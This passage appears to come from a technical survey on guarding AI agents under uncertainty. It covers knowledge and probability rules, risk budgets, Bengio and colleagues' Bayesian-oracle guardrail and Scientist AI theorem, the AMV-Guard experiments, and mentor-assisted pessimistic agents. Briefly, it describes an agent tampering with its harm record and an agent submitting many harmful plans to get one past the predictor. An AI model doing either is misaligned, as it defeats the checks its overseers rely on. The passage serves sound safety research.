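The pipe example divides in the same way into two systems, one where the pressure starts on and one where it starts off. Without a prior probability, the engineer cannot apply the belief rule to a "low" reading, but can still guarantee a bound that holds in both systems. If the agent opens the valve only on "low", the probability that it opens a given valve under pressure is at most 0.1, whatever the previous shift decides. This bound applies to each pipe and does not limit the share of openings that cause accidents. If the previous shift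 leaves every pipe under pressure, the agent opens one in ten of them, and every opening is an accident.

The guarantee for randomised coordinated attack also has this form, because the risk of disagreement is at most 1/R for every choice of inputs and lost messages. So the probability operator in Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's logic describes the uncertainty of the adversary that makes these choices rather than the beliefs of the processes.

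Engineers often know something about the prior probability without knowing its exact value. With this gauge, a "low" reading supports a degree of belief of at least 0.95 if at most about 32 percent of pipes start under pressure.

### A logic of knowledge and probability

Ronald Fagin and Halpern combined knowledge and probability in a single logic, first in 1988 and then in a longer 1994 paper, *Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability*. As Pacuit and Sack present it in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, the language has the usual knowledge operators and formulas that compare a weighted sum of an agent's probabilities with a number. Two examples are P(off) ≥ 0.95 and P(off) − 2P(leak) ≥ 0. The second means that the agent considers "off" at least twice as likely as a leak.

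The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives an example that combines knowledge and probability. A computer picks a bit by an unknown method. If the bit is 0, it tosses a fair coin, and if the bit is 1, it tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. The model has four worlds, one for each combination of bit and toss, and the agent cannot tell them apart. The probability of heads is 1/2 in two of the worlds and 2/3 in the others. The agent therefore does not know that the coin has landed heads, nor that the probability of heads is 1/2. It does know that the probability is *at least* 1/2, because this is true in all four worlds. An agent in a nondeterministic environment can use a similar rule and act only if K(P(safe) ≥ 0.95), which requires the probability of safety to be at least 0.95 however the unknown choice turned out.

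Halpern and Fagin's language has no temporal operators. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, add them, along with a term for the agent's prior probability, the one it has at step 0. Both threshold rules for the pipe can then be written as formulas:

- Belief rule: G(open → P(off) ≥ 0.95)
- Pooled rule for step 1: Prior(X(open ∧ off)) − 0.95 × Prior(X open) ≥ 0

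The second formula in effect requires that the probability of "off", given that the agent opens the valve at step 1, be at least 0.95. Writing it without a fraction avoids dividing by zero if the agent never opens the valve. Such an agent obeys both rules, as well as the original knowledge rule.

A rule with a threshold of 1 can still allow an action that the knowledge rule forbids. Suppose that at each step the plant tosses a fair coin and vents the pipe if it lands heads. The plant will eventually vent the pipe with probability 1, but the agent does not know that it will, because the system includes a run in which every toss lands tails. The two rules agree if every run has a positive probability, as in Zamir and Moses's finite systems.

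Probabilities also make model checking harder. To check G(open → K off), an algorithm only has to compare pairs of runs. But van der Meyden and Patra prove that if the agent has synchronous perfect recall and formulas can refer to the indefinite future, no algorithm can check even very simple formulas about a single agent's probabilities in every finite model.

Checking probabilities over an unlimited time is difficult even without perfect recall, because it involves the *Skolem Problem* of deciding whether a sequence ever contains a zero when each term is a fixed weighted sum of earlier terms, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The probabilities that a finite random system is in a particular state at each step form such a sequence, so deciding whether the probability ever exactly equals a threshold is a problem of this type. Mathematicians have worked on the Skolem Problem since the 1930s, and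 it was still open in July 2026, when *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) was published. With a fixed time limit, the difficulty disappears because a checker can calculate the probabilities one step at a time.

### Many small risks

An agent that knows one valve is safe and knows another is safe also knows that both are safe. But if "probably" means that the probability is above some threshold, two statements can each be probable while their conjunction is not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

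A threshold for single actions therefore does not limit the total risk. With the noisy gauge, opening a valve after a "low" reading carries a 2.7 percent risk of an accident. If an agent opens 26 separate valves this way and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 51 percent. At the 5 percent risk that the belief rule permits, an accident becomes more likely than not after 14 openings.

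Zamir and Moses's theorem covers only actions that an agent performs at most once per run. They point out that one can treat repeated actions as different ones, such as "the third opening". The theorem then applies to each opening separately, but it does not bound their combined risk.

An engineer can limit the total risk by dividing it among the actions. The chance that at least one opening goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent. Requiring a degree of belief of 0.9995 for each opening therefore keeps the total risk over 100 openings to at most 5 percent. A single reading from the noisy gauge can't provide that, so the agent would have to wait until step 3 or get more information. This division can also be too strict, because some actions share the same risk. Opening the same valve at steps 1 and 2, for example, is no more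 likely to cause an accident than opening it once, since the pressure is the same at both steps.

Another option is to give the agent a risk budget for the whole task. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that the budget's effect depends on when the agent has to respect it. In the paper's example, a rover has to choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50 percent chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks causes damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost, calculated at the start, must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor is right 80 percent of the time.

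Suppose the sensor indicates rocks. The probability that tunnel A is rocky is then 0.8, and the expected cost of entering it is 8. The optimal plan under the constraint still enters it, because the sensor was equally likely to indicate no rocks, in which case the expected cost would have been 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is within the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". If the rover replanned after the reading with the same limit, it would choose tunnel B.

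This is the pooled rule's weakness again, because good luck in some runs offsets reckless choices in others. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) likewise concludes that a constraint on cumulative cost, averaged over what the agent might observe, does not ensure safety. An optimal plan under such a constraint may also have to choose actions at random. For example, if an agent earns a reward for every valve it opens at step 1, its best plan under the pooled rule is to open on about one in ten "high" readings.

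Ho and colleagues remedy this by applying the limit after every possible history. The expected cost of what the agent has already done, plus the expected cost of the rest of its plan, must stay within the original budget. They prove that if any plan meets this requirement, there is an optimal one that involves no random choices.

Suppose the maintenance agent is limited to 0.05 expected accidents per shift. It opens one valve after reading "low", which adds 0.027 expected accidents and leaves 0.023. At the next pipe it reads "low" again, but opening that valve would add another 0.027 and exceed the limit, so it waits until the plant has vented the pipe. The belief rule would have let it open both valves at step 1, and any number after that.

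A designer can also require that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every belief in the agent's future sequence meets a given threshold. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) describes this constraint. The agent that opens on one in ten "high" readings acts with a degree of belief of 0.308 in 2.6 percent of runs. If we apply the constraint to openings, this agent would pass with ε set to 5 percent and fail with ε set to 1 percent.

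The length of time a budget covers matters as much as its size. If the plant renews the maintenance agent's budget of 0.05 at the start of every shift, and the agent always uses all of it, the plant can expect an accident about once every 20 shifts.

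## Bounding the risk when the model of the world may be wrong

The calculations in the previous section relied on the model's assumptions that one pipe in five starts under pressure and that the gauge is wrong one time in ten. If the real gauge is wrong half the time, a reading of "low" carries no information, and the agent can satisfy the 95 percent rule in the model while 20 percent of its openings cause accidents. An engineer who doubts the numbers can give the agent several candidate *theories* and have it judge them by the evidence. Each theory is a complete probabilistic model of what the agent may observe and how likely harm is.

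### How an average can hide a correct warning

One way to use the theories is to average their estimates of the risk, giving more weight to more plausible theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a committee to show how this can fail. The members' theories all fit the available data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If most members agree with the correct member about an action, the average is a good guide. But suppose the correct member puts the probability of harm at 90 percent and the nine others put it at zero. The average is 9 percent, which may be low enough for the committee to go ahead. If the committee uses its highest estimate instead, it can never underestimate the risk.

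If the agent always deferred to the theory that predicts the most harm, a single far-fetched theory could block every action. The agent therefore needs a way to decide which theories are still plausible enough to consider.

Suppose three theories about the gauge on the pipe differ in how many of the pipes that show "low" at step 1 are really under pressure. Before the agent may open any valves at step 1, technicians test the pressure in some of these pipes. A theory's *posterior* is its probability given the test results. We calculate it by multiplying the theory's prior probability by the probability of the results under that theory, then dividing by the sum of these products for all three theories. The table assumes that every test finds the pressure off.

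| Theory | Risk after "low" | Prior | After 2 tests | After 7 tests | After 45 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound gauge | 1% | 0.70 | 0.776 | 0.869 | 0.996 |
| Worn gauge | 10% | 0.20 | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.0039 |
| Sticking gauge | 40% | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.0037 | almost 0 |
| *Average risk* | | 6.7% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

If the agent may take a risk of up to 5 percent, averaging lets it open valves once the gauge has passed two tests. But a sticking gauge has a 36 percent chance of passing both, and the agent would then take a 40 percent risk each time it opens a valve.

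### How far the true theory can fall

Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's posterior, but Bengio and colleagues use a limit on how far it can fall. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior. For example, if the gauge is sticking and the prior of "sticking" is 0.10, setting δ to 0.05 gives at least a 95 percent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

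The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. At the start, W for "sticking" is 10. If the gauge really is sticking, the first test finds the pressure off with probability 0.6, which raises W to 15.55, and finds it on with probability 0.4, which lowers W to 1.675. The expected value of W after the test is 0.6 × 15.55 + 0.4 × 1.675 = 10, the same as before the test.

This works for any set of theories. Let p be the true theory's current posterior. Let T(z) be the probability of an observation z under the true theory, and M(z) its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. After z, the true theory's posterior becomes p × T(z)/M(z), so W becomes M(z)/(p × T(z)). To find the expected value of W, we multiply this by T(z) and add up over all observations. T(z) cancels, leaving the sum of M(z)/p. Because the probabilities M(z) add up to 1,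 this sum is at most 1/p, the current value of W, so W never increases in expectation.

Ville's inequality completes the proof. If a positive quantity never grows in expectation, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share. If the price had more than a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, sell it if it reached that value, and profit on average, which is impossible if the price never grows in expectation.

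### The most pessimistic plausible theory

The agent ranks its theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The rule comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), where a learner uses it to select plausible models of the person it is imitating. The agent always keeps the most probable theory, and a smaller α lets it keep more of the others.

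If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever. This follows because its posterior stays above α, while the combined posterior is never more than 1. The true risk of any action is then no higher than the highest risk under any theory in the set. The guarantee covers all times and all actions at once, so the agent can consult the set any number of times.

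In the pipe example, the engineer doesn't know which theory is true, so α has to be small enough for the one with the lowest prior. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005. Suppose the engineer chooses 0.004. The agent then has to assume a risk of 40 percent until the seventh test, which removes "sticking" from the set, and a risk of 10 percent until the forty-fifth, which removes "worn". It may open valves at step 1 only after that. If the gauge is sticking, the chance that the first seven tests all find the pressure off is 0.6⁷, or 2.8 percent. Other sequences of results could also remove the true theory, but the total probability of removing it is at most 5 percent. A removed theory can return to the set. If the eighth test finds a pipe under pressure, the posterior of "sticking" rises from 0.0037 to 0.065, and the agent has to assume a risk of 40 percent again.

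Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no such set. It equals the largest product of posterior and risk, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. After two safe tests, the bound for the sticking gauge is 366 percent, which is useless. A third result applies when the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. The agent may then use the risk under whichever theory has the largest product of posterior and risk, but this is guaranteed to be cautious enough only after some unknown number of observations. After two safe tests, this rule selects "worn", with a risk of 10 percent, which is far too low if the gauge is sticking.

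### Plausible theories and the K operator

A guard based on plausible theories requires the risk to be acceptable under every theory in the set, just as K(off) requires the pressure to be off at every point the agent can't distinguish from the current one. The guard most resembles the earlier rule K(P(safe) ≥ 0.95), except that the unknown is which theory is correct rather than what the previous shift chose.

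An agent can rule out a run only if the run conflicts with its observations, whereas the guard drops a theory once it becomes improbable enough. Any number of safe tests is possible with a sticking gauge, so an agent that had to rule out sticking completely could never open a valve at step 1. The guard eventually lets it do so, but the plausible theories may all be wrong, with a probability of up to δ, whereas whatever an agent knows is true. The guard may also have to readmit a theory it has dropped, while an agent with synchronous perfect recall never has to reconsider a run it has ruled out.

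Control engineers have a similar choice when they learn a machine's dynamics from data. According to *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025), existing methods typically either enforce safety for every model in a credible set or require safety with high probability under a Bayesian model.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guards on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to a lever's average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by considering them all equally likely. It chooses levers at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards, and learns from the rewards it receives. If a single reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The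 setup represents a conflict between safety and what a user wants, such as profit. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guard blocks every lever.

The table summarises each guard's results over 10,000 episodes. Each guard blocked any lever whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold, and Bengio and colleagues tried several thresholds.

| Guard | Result |
|---|---|
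| True theory, which a real agent would not have | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 10 percent |
| Average over all theories | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it blocked almost every lever |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
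| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely blocked a lever |
| Largest product of posterior and risk | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low α |

A 10 percent threshold is unsafe even with perfect knowledge of the machine, because the risk accumulates with each pull. At 10 percent per pull, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93 percent.

The guarantee was of little practical use here because, with 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95 percent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and the guard blocked nearly everything at very low values of α. The experiment also favoured averaging. The simulation drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so an average over theories is correct in the long run. Pessimism should help most when the prior gives the true theory too little weight, which this experiment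 did not test.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guard's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for levers with a true risk of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low. Less dangerous levers raised the overall figure, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would miss the errors that matter most.

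### When the true theory is missing or improbable

All these bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior. Suppose that half the pipes showing "low" are under pressure, but the agent has only two theories, under which the share is 30 percent or 70 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove, using an equivalent example with coin tosses, that the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other, however much data the agent collects. The guard will therefore repeatedly calculate the risk as 30 percent when it is 50 percent.

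With other sets of theories, the posterior may settle on the theory that best predicts the observations, though a different theory may better predict harm. Suppose the gauge works in summer but sticks below freezing, and the technicians test only in summer. If none of the agent's theories accounts for the weather, the agent becomes confident that the gauge is sound, and in winter it opens valves that are under pressure.

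Adding the theory "Sound in summer, sticking below freezing" solves this problem. Summer tests cannot distinguish this theory from "sound", so it remains plausible if its prior is high enough. The guard then lets the agent open valves in summer but stops it at the first frost, before any accident has happened.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts harm itself, and another predicts what will be recorded. As long as the record is accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two theories, so both stay in the set if α is small enough. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guard can block even the first attempt to tamper.

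A broad prior is more likely to include the true theory, but it gives each theory less probability. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α must be smaller still. The number of tests needed grows much more slowly than α shrinks. If the gauge is sound and one test in a hundred finds pressure, excluding "worn" with an α that small would take roughly 1,000 tests, compared with about 60 when α is 0.004.

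Some theories are harder to exclude, such as the theory that the gauge will fail tomorrow. No test so far can refute it, and tomorrow the agent can consider the same theory about the following day, so it may remain too cautious to act. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among the open problems. They suggest that a mentor could help by showing the agent what is safe. The next section discusses this approach.

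### Getting the probabilities and defining harm

The theorems assume that the agent can calculate exact posteriors, which is easy for 1,024 theories but not for theories of the whole world. In a forum post also called *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that building such an "oracle" is probably the hard part, and describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

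The proposed solution is to train a neural network to estimate the posteriors. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power can bring these estimates closer to the true posteriors without more data. More powerful computers could therefore make the guard safer. But finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior, because the program has to search for plausible theories that predict harm. If it misses the one theory that correctly predicts harm, the bound may fail just as if that theory had never been on the list.

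Someone also has to define harm. Mathematically, harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't, such as a valve opening under pressure. For a rule written in ordinary language, like "Don't endanger the crew", Bengio and colleagues suggest treating each interpretation as part of a theory. The guard would then block an action if any interpretation still in the plausible set makes it dangerous.

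### A guard that compares acting with abstaining

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a different guard for a system called Scientist AI. The system's *predictor* is a model trained to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. The data keep "Someone claimed X" separate from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

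A prediction can cause harm if people act on it. Before releasing one, the guard uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the prediction and if it abstains. It then converts each probability p to *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the log-odds of harm are higher with release than with abstention by at least a set threshold, the guard withholds the prediction.

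Suppose a crew asks whether the pressure is off and will open the valve at step 1 if the answer is "probably". Otherwise it will wait until step 3, which carries a 0.1 percent risk of some other accident. After two safe tests, the average risk of opening the valve is 4.2 percent. This is below the fixed limit of 5 percent, but the odds of harm are about 44 times as high as if the crew waited. A guard that allows less than a tenfold increase in the odds would withhold the answer "probably".

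This guard relies on a predictor that approximates the posterior average over theories, rather than on the most pessimistic plausible theory. It can still respond to a danger predicted by an unlikely theory when abstaining is very safe. In the example, the sticking-gauge theory has a posterior of only 0.041, but it adds 1.6 percentage points to a risk that would otherwise be 0.1 percent. The same threshold protects much less when abstaining is dangerous. It would block an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 50,000, but allow one that raised it from 50 percent to 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that abstaining is the conservative choice. They say the threshold needs separate analysis if abstaining carries its own risks, as when a crew needs to know whether to evacuate.

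### What the safety theorem bounds

The trained predictor will never match the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it, even with the guard in place, would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a second threshold, compared with always abstaining. They calculate this increase using the exact posterior, not the predictor's own estimates.

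Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior. At every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a million, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a thousand. The proof only averages over the bands, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small.

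Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the system guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if the guard wrongly approves 10,000 critical messages, 100 to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors in one neural network are unlikely to be independent, because a single misconception, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, might cause all 10,000. If one predictor in a thousand in some band had that misconception, R would be at least one in a thousand. The theorem does not assume independence, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for a small R weakens if harmful errors follow patterns that are common among predictors with the same loss.

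Their argument that C is small rests on how they train the predictor. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, so training does not directly push it towards causing harm. Dangerous predictors could become more common only if they shared features that training favours for other reasons. Researchers cannot calculate C or R in practice. They could show that a proposed value of R is too small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

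The guard limits the risk of each answer, not the total risk, so even a perfect predictor might not be safe enough. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the total stays acceptable when the guard uses the exact posterior. Under that assumption, they also have a simpler result that does not depend on C or R. If more computing power brings the predictor closer and closer to the exact posterior, the guarded system becomes safe in the limit. Both results measure safety by the posterior instead of the truth. If the data contain no sign that the gauge sticks in winter, the posterior may give that possibility little weight, and a predictor that matches the posterior exactly could still release a dangerous answer.

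The theorem covers only dangers that arise from the predictor itself. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the non-profit organisation developing Scientist AI, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built on the predictor. Yet LawZero wants to use the predictor to check the actions of other AI systems, which may search for its mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved.

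## Checking, asking or abstaining when safety is not known

The rule "Open the valve only if you know that the pressure is off" forbids opening the valve without that knowledge but doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. The agent can look for more evidence, ask someone, or abstain, for example by waiting for the plant to vent the pipe. If small risks are acceptable at the plant, the agent can also go ahead. Each option has drawbacks, and the best choice depends on how bad an accident would be.

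### What a second reading is worth

Suppose the noisy gauge has shown "low", which leaves a 2.7 percent chance that the pipe is under pressure. The agent can open the valve now, wait until step 3, or read a second gauge before deciding. The second gauge is also right nine times in ten and errs independently of the first. The loss is 1 for waiting, 0.1 for reading the second gauge, and θ for an accident.

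The second gauge shows "low" with probability 0.973 × 0.9 + 0.027 × 0.1 = 0.878, and the chance of pressure then falls to about 0.3 percent. It shows "high" with probability 0.122, and the chance of pressure then rises to about 20 percent. If the agent opens the valve after a second "low" and waits after "high", the expected costs are:

- Open now: 0.027θ
- Wait: 1
- Check, then decide: 0.1 + 0.0027θ + 0.122

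The expected loss from checking is the sum of 0.1 for the reading, 0.0027θ for accidents when both gauges wrongly show "low", and 0.122 for the waits after "high". This is less than the expected loss from opening the valve at once if θ is above about 9, and less than the loss from waiting if θ is below about 288.

| Cost of an accident | Open now | Check first | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
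| 4 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1 | Open now |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 1 | Check first |
| 100 | 2.70 | 0.49 | 1 | Check first |
| 300 | 8.10 | 1.03 | 1 | Wait |

If the loss from an accident is below 5, the agent should open the valve even after "high", so the reading cannot change its decision. The same is true above 325, where the agent should wait even after a second "low". Between 5 and 9, and between 288 and 325, the reading could change the decision, but its expected benefit is less than the 0.1 deducted for taking it.

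Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that any single imperfect check produces this pattern, although the middle range disappears if the check costs too much. If the second gauge were perfect, checking would be worthwhile however costly the accident, provided the reading cost less than 0.973. The original knowledge rule amounts to assigning an accident infinite cost, so an agent bound by it should not pay for readings from fallible gauges.

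A check has value only if the agent would act differently on different results, because the check alone does not lower the expected risk of the action. The average risk after the second reading, 0.878 × 0.3 percent + 0.122 × 20 percent, is the same 2.7 percent as before.

Two checks can be worth making together even if neither is worth making alone. Suppose an accident carries a loss of 400, so that one more "low" would not justify opening the valve. The agent can read two more independent gauges, at a loss of 0.1 each, and open the valve only if both show "low". If it stops reading at the first "high", its expected loss is about 0.51, roughly half the loss from waiting.

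The same calculation shows when an agent should recheck a stored note. If the plant may put the pipe back under pressure, the note "The gauge showed 'low' at step 1" becomes weaker evidence as time passes. Once the chance of pressure reaches 20 percent, the agent should check if the loss from an accident is between 2 and 32, and wait if the loss is greater.

All of this assumes that looking does not change anything. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested five language models on puzzles where that assumption fails. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once, but whatever it has read stays true, so reading a record can make it impossible to change a fact the agent needs to change. Four of the models read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules prevented only a third to a half of these mistakes in three of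 those four models and did not help the other.

### Testing the decision rule

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a guard for agents that act on memories from earlier sessions. In their example, an agent has a 60-day-old shipping address, which it can reasonably use for routine documents but should confirm before shipping something valuable. No score based on the memory alone can distinguish the two cases, because the memory is the same in both.

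Before an action that would change something, AMV-Guard lists the facts the action depends on, estimates the probability that each is wrong, and makes a check only if the result could change the decision enough to make the check worthwhile. When no single check is worthwhile, it looks two checks ahead. On the data used to tune the guard, this lookahead raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17 to 100 percent.

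The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for messages and device settings. An agent first stored facts it had observed. The experimenters then either secretly changed something in the environment or left it alone, and the agent worked from memory until it proposed an action. The experimenters ran 640 cases three times each. A smaller test in AppWorld, another simulated environment, used 100 tasks, each with both current and outdated memories. Each action in AppWorld had one combined condition and one check, so this test did not cover choosing between checks.

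| Environment and guard | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Agent acted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, no guard | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| ToolSandbox, checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |
| AppWorld, no guard | 19.0% | 0 | 100% | 35.5% |
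| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 5.60 | 37.4% | 11.0% |
| AppWorld, checks chosen in advance | 8.4% | 2.66 | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 2.09 | 57.4% | 28.0% |

As with shields, it also matters how often the agent acted. In ToolSandbox the agent acted in less than half of the cases. AMV-Guard let through every action that was safe as first proposed, so the low rate was not due to excessive caution. The agent could also complete a task without acting if a check showed that nothing more needed to be done. A guard that checked everything was less safe because it did not weigh the remaining risk before letting an action through.

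The AppWorld results are weaker. AMV-Guard let through only 70.5 percent of safe actions, and the test was too small to show whether the guard was better than choosing the checks in advance. In ToolSandbox, 7.0 percent of episodes still ended in harm, counting cases where the agent had chosen the wrong action to begin with.

Another experiment kept the action and the memories the same and varied only the penalty for an error. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-penalty cases, 15.8 percent of the medium-penalty cases and 62.8 percent of the high-penalty cases. It let through no harmful actions at the high penalty, but did so in 64.2 percent of cases at the medium penalty. Whoever sets the penalty therefore strongly influences how many harmful actions the guard allows.

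### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may not know what to check, but it may still be able to ask a *mentor*, a trusted source such as a human operator, what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can do this. The agent has a large set of world-models and updates their probabilities as it observes the world. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected reward across the selected models. These models resemble the plausible theories of the previous section, but the agent uses them to choose its own plan instead of to veto someone else's.

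Such an agent would rarely try anything new on its own. At each step, it therefore samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses the action if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

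Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's plan eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety result covers any event that has never happened, such as a valve opening under pressure. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c depends on the event.

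The proof uses a "trap" model that matches the true one until a valve first opens under pressure, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until that happens, both models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c. If β is high enough, the trap model stays in the agent's set, and opening a valve under pressure has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The agent doesn't need to be told that such an accident is bad, because its set contains a trap model for every event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory.

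This protection can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a 95 percent guarantee requires β to be 0.99995. The theorem also covers harmless events, so the agent may be just as reluctant to be the first to open a valve of a new colour.

Like the bounds in the previous section, these results assume that the prior includes the true world-model and that the agent calculates the probabilities exactly. They also assume that the agent's candidate models of the mentor include the mentor's actual policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They don't show how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

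### How often the agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help an agent needs. In each round, the agent receives an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken across all rounds, and its *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never learns how risky its actions were, so it can learn only by asking.

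The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, under which copying what the mentor would do for a similar input changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs.

Even with this assumption, they prove that an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Suppose there are a million rounds, with inputs drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1, which is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies at random between sections, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

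An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and can only guess in them. Even if it never errs elsewhere, it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the safe actions never causes a catastrophe.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best possible learner. A finite *VC dimension* is also enough if the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of actions.

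For example, suppose the mentor opens a valve whenever the needle on a gauge is below a mark, and the agent has to learn where the mark is. An opponent can always choose a reading between the highest known "open" and the lowest known "wait", so the number of possible mistakes is unlimited. But if the readings are spread out, few of them fall into this shrinking gap. The VC dimension is 1, because no mark makes the mentor open at a higher reading and wait at a lower one.

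Under either condition, both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates the weights after questions asked at random times. It follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but asks the mentor if the current input is too far from every stored input where the mentor chose the action that policy selects. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the risk of each one.

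### Mistakes with lasting effects

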